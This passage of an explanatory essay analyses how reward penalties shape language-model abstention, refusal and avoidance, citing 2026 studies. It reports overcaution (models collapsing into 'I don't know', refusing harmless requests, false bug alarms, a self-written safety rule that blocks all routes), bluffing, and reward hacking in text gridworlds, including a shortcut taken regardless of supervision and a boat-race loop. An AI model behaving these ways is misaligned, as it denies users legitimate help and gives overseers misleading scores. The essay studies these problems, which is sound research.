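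Suppose a group contains six wrong answers and two abstentions, and abstentions score 0. If the penalty for an error is 1 point, the average is −0.75, so the abstentions are 0.75 above it and the errors 0.25 below. If the penalty is 9 points, both distances are nine times as large, but so is the standard deviation. Dividing the distances by the standard deviation therefore gives 1.73 for the abstentions and −0.58 for the errors in both cases. The penalty's size affects the result only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

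TruthRL's formula includes the same division. Its three rewards rank in the same order in every row of the last table, so the differences in abstention must have come from mixed groups or from chance differences between runs.

He and colleagues left out the division and wrote a confidence target into each prompt, with the matching penalty in the reward. For high targets, they also shrank all three rewards as training went on, because a target near 100% implies a very large penalty that can destabilise training. Shrinking the rewards in proportion doesn't change the threshold. With Qwen3-4B-Base and 30,000 training questions from mathematics and general knowledge, the average abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% at a target of 10% to 49% at a target of 90%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The penalty therefore changed the model's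 behaviour, but at the highest target the model still answered questions it should have abstained from.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had less success with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. They trained two versions on the same prompts with varying thresholds, but the penalty followed the threshold in only one version and stayed fixed in the other. Neither this change nor the others they tried in training brought a consistent gain, but they used only 504 training questions, so longer training might have made a difference.

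On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a separate program that decided which of the original model's answers to show did better than a filter based on the model's own confidence. It raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, it still scored worse than a system that always abstained.

### Collapse into "I don't know"

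Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found that a large penalty for errors can make a model almost stop answering. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, where it initially got 70% of its answers right. At that success rate, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the penalty for an error is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 points. In a run with a penalty of about 2.9, the model kept answering most problems. In both runs with a penalty of about 9, it was answering at most 3% of problems by the end.

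A penalty of 9 makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence, so the best policy would still answer every problem that the model solves more than nine times in ten. If the model had such problems, it should not have stopped answering entirely. Training probably strengthened a general tendency to say "I don't know", because abstaining was the better choice on average. Once almost every response in a group is an abstention, the group contains no better response to reinforce, so the model, like an unlucky learner in the hot stove effect, no longer gets the evidence that would change its behaviour.

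With a penalty of 2.9, the model may have kept answering because it got better at maths before it could learn to abstain instead. Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether improvement can prevent avoidance in this way in a different task, where a model had to say whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. Saying that it followed guaranteed a reward, even without a proof. Saying that it didn't follow earned a larger reward, but only if the model also listed everything that did follow and a checker accepted the list. The safe option in this task was to claim that the conclusion followed, whether or not it did, rather than to abstain.

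They compared this reward with a lottery that rewarded the riskier answer at random, at the untrained model's success rate. The two rewards had the same expected value at the start, but only the checked reward increased as the model improved. In nine matched pairs of runs where bluffing initially had the higher expected reward, five of the checked runs ended mostly honest and two were undecided, while all nine lottery runs ended in bluffing. At least four of the five had fallen below 50% honest before recovering. Since only the reward differed within a pair, the chance to get more reward by improving must have caused the difference in outcomes.

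The order of training also affected honesty. On a harder version of the task, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model to give valid proofs and lists, with no reward for bluffs, and then introduced the reward that favoured bluffing. In three runs the model ended 78 to 82% honest, compared with 20 to 47% for a model trained with that reward from the start. This supports Knox and colleagues' suggestion that designers start with a small penalty and raise it as the agent improves, though nobody tested the schedule on "I don't know".

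### Refusing harmless requests

When a model decides whether to refuse, the risk depends on the request as well as the answer. Suppose somebody asks the household robot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Most people who ask want to avoid an accident, but a few want to cause harm. Let helping with a harmless request earn 1 point, helping with a harmful one lose L points and refusing earn nothing. If the request is harmful with probability h, helping has an expected reward of (1 − h) − hL, so the robot should refuse when h > 1/(1 + L).

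The table shows what two penalties would do to 1,000 hypothetical requests.

| Kind of request | Number | Chance of harm | L = 9, refuses above 10% | L = 99, refuses above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 0.1% | Helps | Helps |
| Ambiguous | 90 | 5% | Helps | Refuses |
| Suspicious | 10 | 80% | Refuses | Refuses |

With the lower penalty, the robot refuses about 2 harmless requests and helps with about 5 harmful ones. With the higher penalty, it refuses 87 or 88 harmless requests and helps with about 1 harmful one. If helping with a harmful request really does 9 points of damage, the higher penalty prevents 40.5 points of damage but loses 85.5 points of useful help, so the extra refusals are excess avoidance. If the damage is 99 points, the extra refusals are worthwhile.

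A designer could also penalize the robot for refusing harmless requests, much like penalizing it for idle hours. With L at 99, the penalty would have to exceed about 4.2 points before the robot helped with the ambiguous requests. A cautious answer could work better than a penalty. Suppose the robot names the products to keep apart but leaves out anything that would help somebody use them as a weapon. If this answer is worth 0.7 points with a harmless user and does a tenth of the damage with a harmful one, its expected reward on an ambiguous request is 0.17, so the robot would give it even without a penalty for refusing.

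Penalizing needless refusals can bring back guessing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model on both solvable and unsolvable problems. On a solvable problem, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unsolvable one, "I don't know" scores 0.3, or 1 if the model also gives a correct clarification. The model should therefore always guess on problems it identifies as solvable, however slim its chances, because even a wrong answer scores better than "I don't know".

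Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments with code show how rewarding warnings can lead to false alarms. Two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, judged whether short programs were correct. Saying "correct" always earned a fixed reward. Saying "buggy" earned a larger reward if the model supplied an input on which the program failed, and nothing otherwise, so a false alarm could never earn a reward.

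| Expected pay for flagging a buggy program, compared with calling it correct | Coder model: correct programs called correct | Phi model: correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 80% | 74% |
| Twice as much | 79% | 78% |
| Three times as much | 45% | 52% |

At the higher ratio, both models raised false alarms on about half of the correct programs, even though they lost the fixed reward each time. Bottman and Oblomkov explain that each training update on buggy programs also shifted the models' verdicts on correct ones. They calculated from measurements made before this training that this side effect would start to dominate at a ratio of about 2.2. In another run, they trained the coder model only on buggy programs, at a ratio of 1.25, and after 30 steps it called every correct program buggy.

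These are single runs, and flagging a program is not the same as refusing a request, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often a chatbot refuses harmless questions. But they suggest that a designer who rewards refusals of harmful requests should also include plenty of harmless requests in training, and measure both how often the model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones.

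### Charging for tools and for length

A language model can often reduce its risk of error by using a tool, such as a search engine. The robot can do the same by checking the milk's label. Suppose the robot is 60% sure of its answer, and the label settles the question 80% of the time and is unreadable the other 20%.

If errors carry no penalty, the robot averages 0.6 points by guessing and 0.92 by checking first, so checking is worth at most 0.32 points. If the robot loses 3 points for an error, guessing is worse than saying "I don't know", which earns nothing. Checking first now averages 0.8 points, because the robot answers when it can read the label and abstains when it can't. A heavier penalty for errors therefore makes the tool more valuable, just as a heavier penalty for fires made careful cooking more attractive.

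A penalty for using the tool can undo this. Suppose a look in the fridge actually loses the household 0.1 points. If the designer deducts 0.5 points per look, the robot still checks when errors lose 3 points, but guesses when they lose nothing. If the designer deducts 0.9, the robot says "I don't know" when errors lose 3 points, although checking would have been worthwhile for the household.

In TruthRL, models avoided fewer questions when they had better information. With a neutral abstention reward, Llama's abstention rate was 48.5% without retrieved documents and 36.8% with them, and Qwen's was 68.5% and 47.8%. The models didn't choose whether to search and weren't penalized for searching, so these results don't show how such a penalty would affect abstention. Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing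 when the search fails.

A length penalty works in a similar way. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a model an action that stops its answer at any point and earns a fixed reward, which the designer can adjust to control how often the model quits. Suppose quitting earns 0.3, a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0. The model should quit once its chance of finishing correctly drops below 30%. If each further paragraph reduces the reward by 0.05 and the model needs ten more, it should quit unless that chance is above 80%. A length penalty can therefore make a model abandon hard problems that it would probably have solved, while hardly affecting easy ones.

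### The safety gridworlds in text

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) made text versions of the nine grids that Leike and colleagues built in 2017, so that language models could play them. In some of these grids, the agent's reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designer wants. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but didn't explain the goal or the rewards.

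The first tests used four models without any training on the grids: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length before it acts. One grid has a shortcut that is penalized only while a supervisor is present, though the designer wants the agent to avoid it at all times. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of reward but only 13.4 on the hidden score. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one square, as the agents tested in 2017 had, while the reasoning version of Qwen completed laps.

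A model could score well by accident. In the off-switch grid, the reasoning version of Qwen scored 41.3 on the hidden measure, where the maximum is roughly 40, because it didn't avoid being interrupted. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect. A designer who looked only at the score might have concluded that the model accepted being stopped.

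Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the grids. Training worked well on a grid whose layout changes between training and testing. But in the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned the back-and-forth trick, so they ended with about 22 points of reward and a hidden score near zero. The untrained versions had scored poorly on both measures, so the gap appeared during training.

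The clearest case of avoidance came from a grid in which the agent must cross an island to reach a goal. The agent loses 1 point per step, and stepping into the water ends the episode. The models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. Çağatan and Zhao think the models mistook the water for the goal because both end the episode, and that the step penalty reinforced the mistake because the agent lost fewer points by ending early than by wandering.

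The agent in the earlier 100-step example also failed on purpose to escape a penalty of 1 point per step, but failing was its best plan. On the island, the best plan is to reach the goal, which earns about 45 points, and the 14-billion-parameter model learned to do this in one of its three training runs. The larger models in the first test reached the goal almost every time without training. The smaller models therefore failed mainly because they did not learn the best plan.

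Several changes to the training didn't help. Giving credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes didn't change the result on the island or in the supervisor grid. In the supervisor grid, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut, and showing the model ten of its past steps instead of two made no difference. A small bonus for varied behaviour changed little, and a larger one made the models' output incoherent.

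Çağatan and Zhao didn't vary the step penalty, so their experiment can't establish that the penalty caused the models to walk into the water. A run without the penalty, or with a smaller one, would test this. Cullen and colleagues' language-model experiment with DReST is stronger evidence of causation, because they compared models trained on similar grids with different rewards.

A language model can also write its own rules for avoiding danger. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an agent in such grids receives only a yes-or-no warning of danger. Under one rule it wrote, the agent must never enter a square marked W, must prefer a longer safe path to any shorter one that passes near W, and must widen the zone it avoids after any warning. The rule doesn't weigh danger against reward, so no reward could justify going closer. On a narrow island, an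 agent that followed the rule strictly could rule out every route to the goal.
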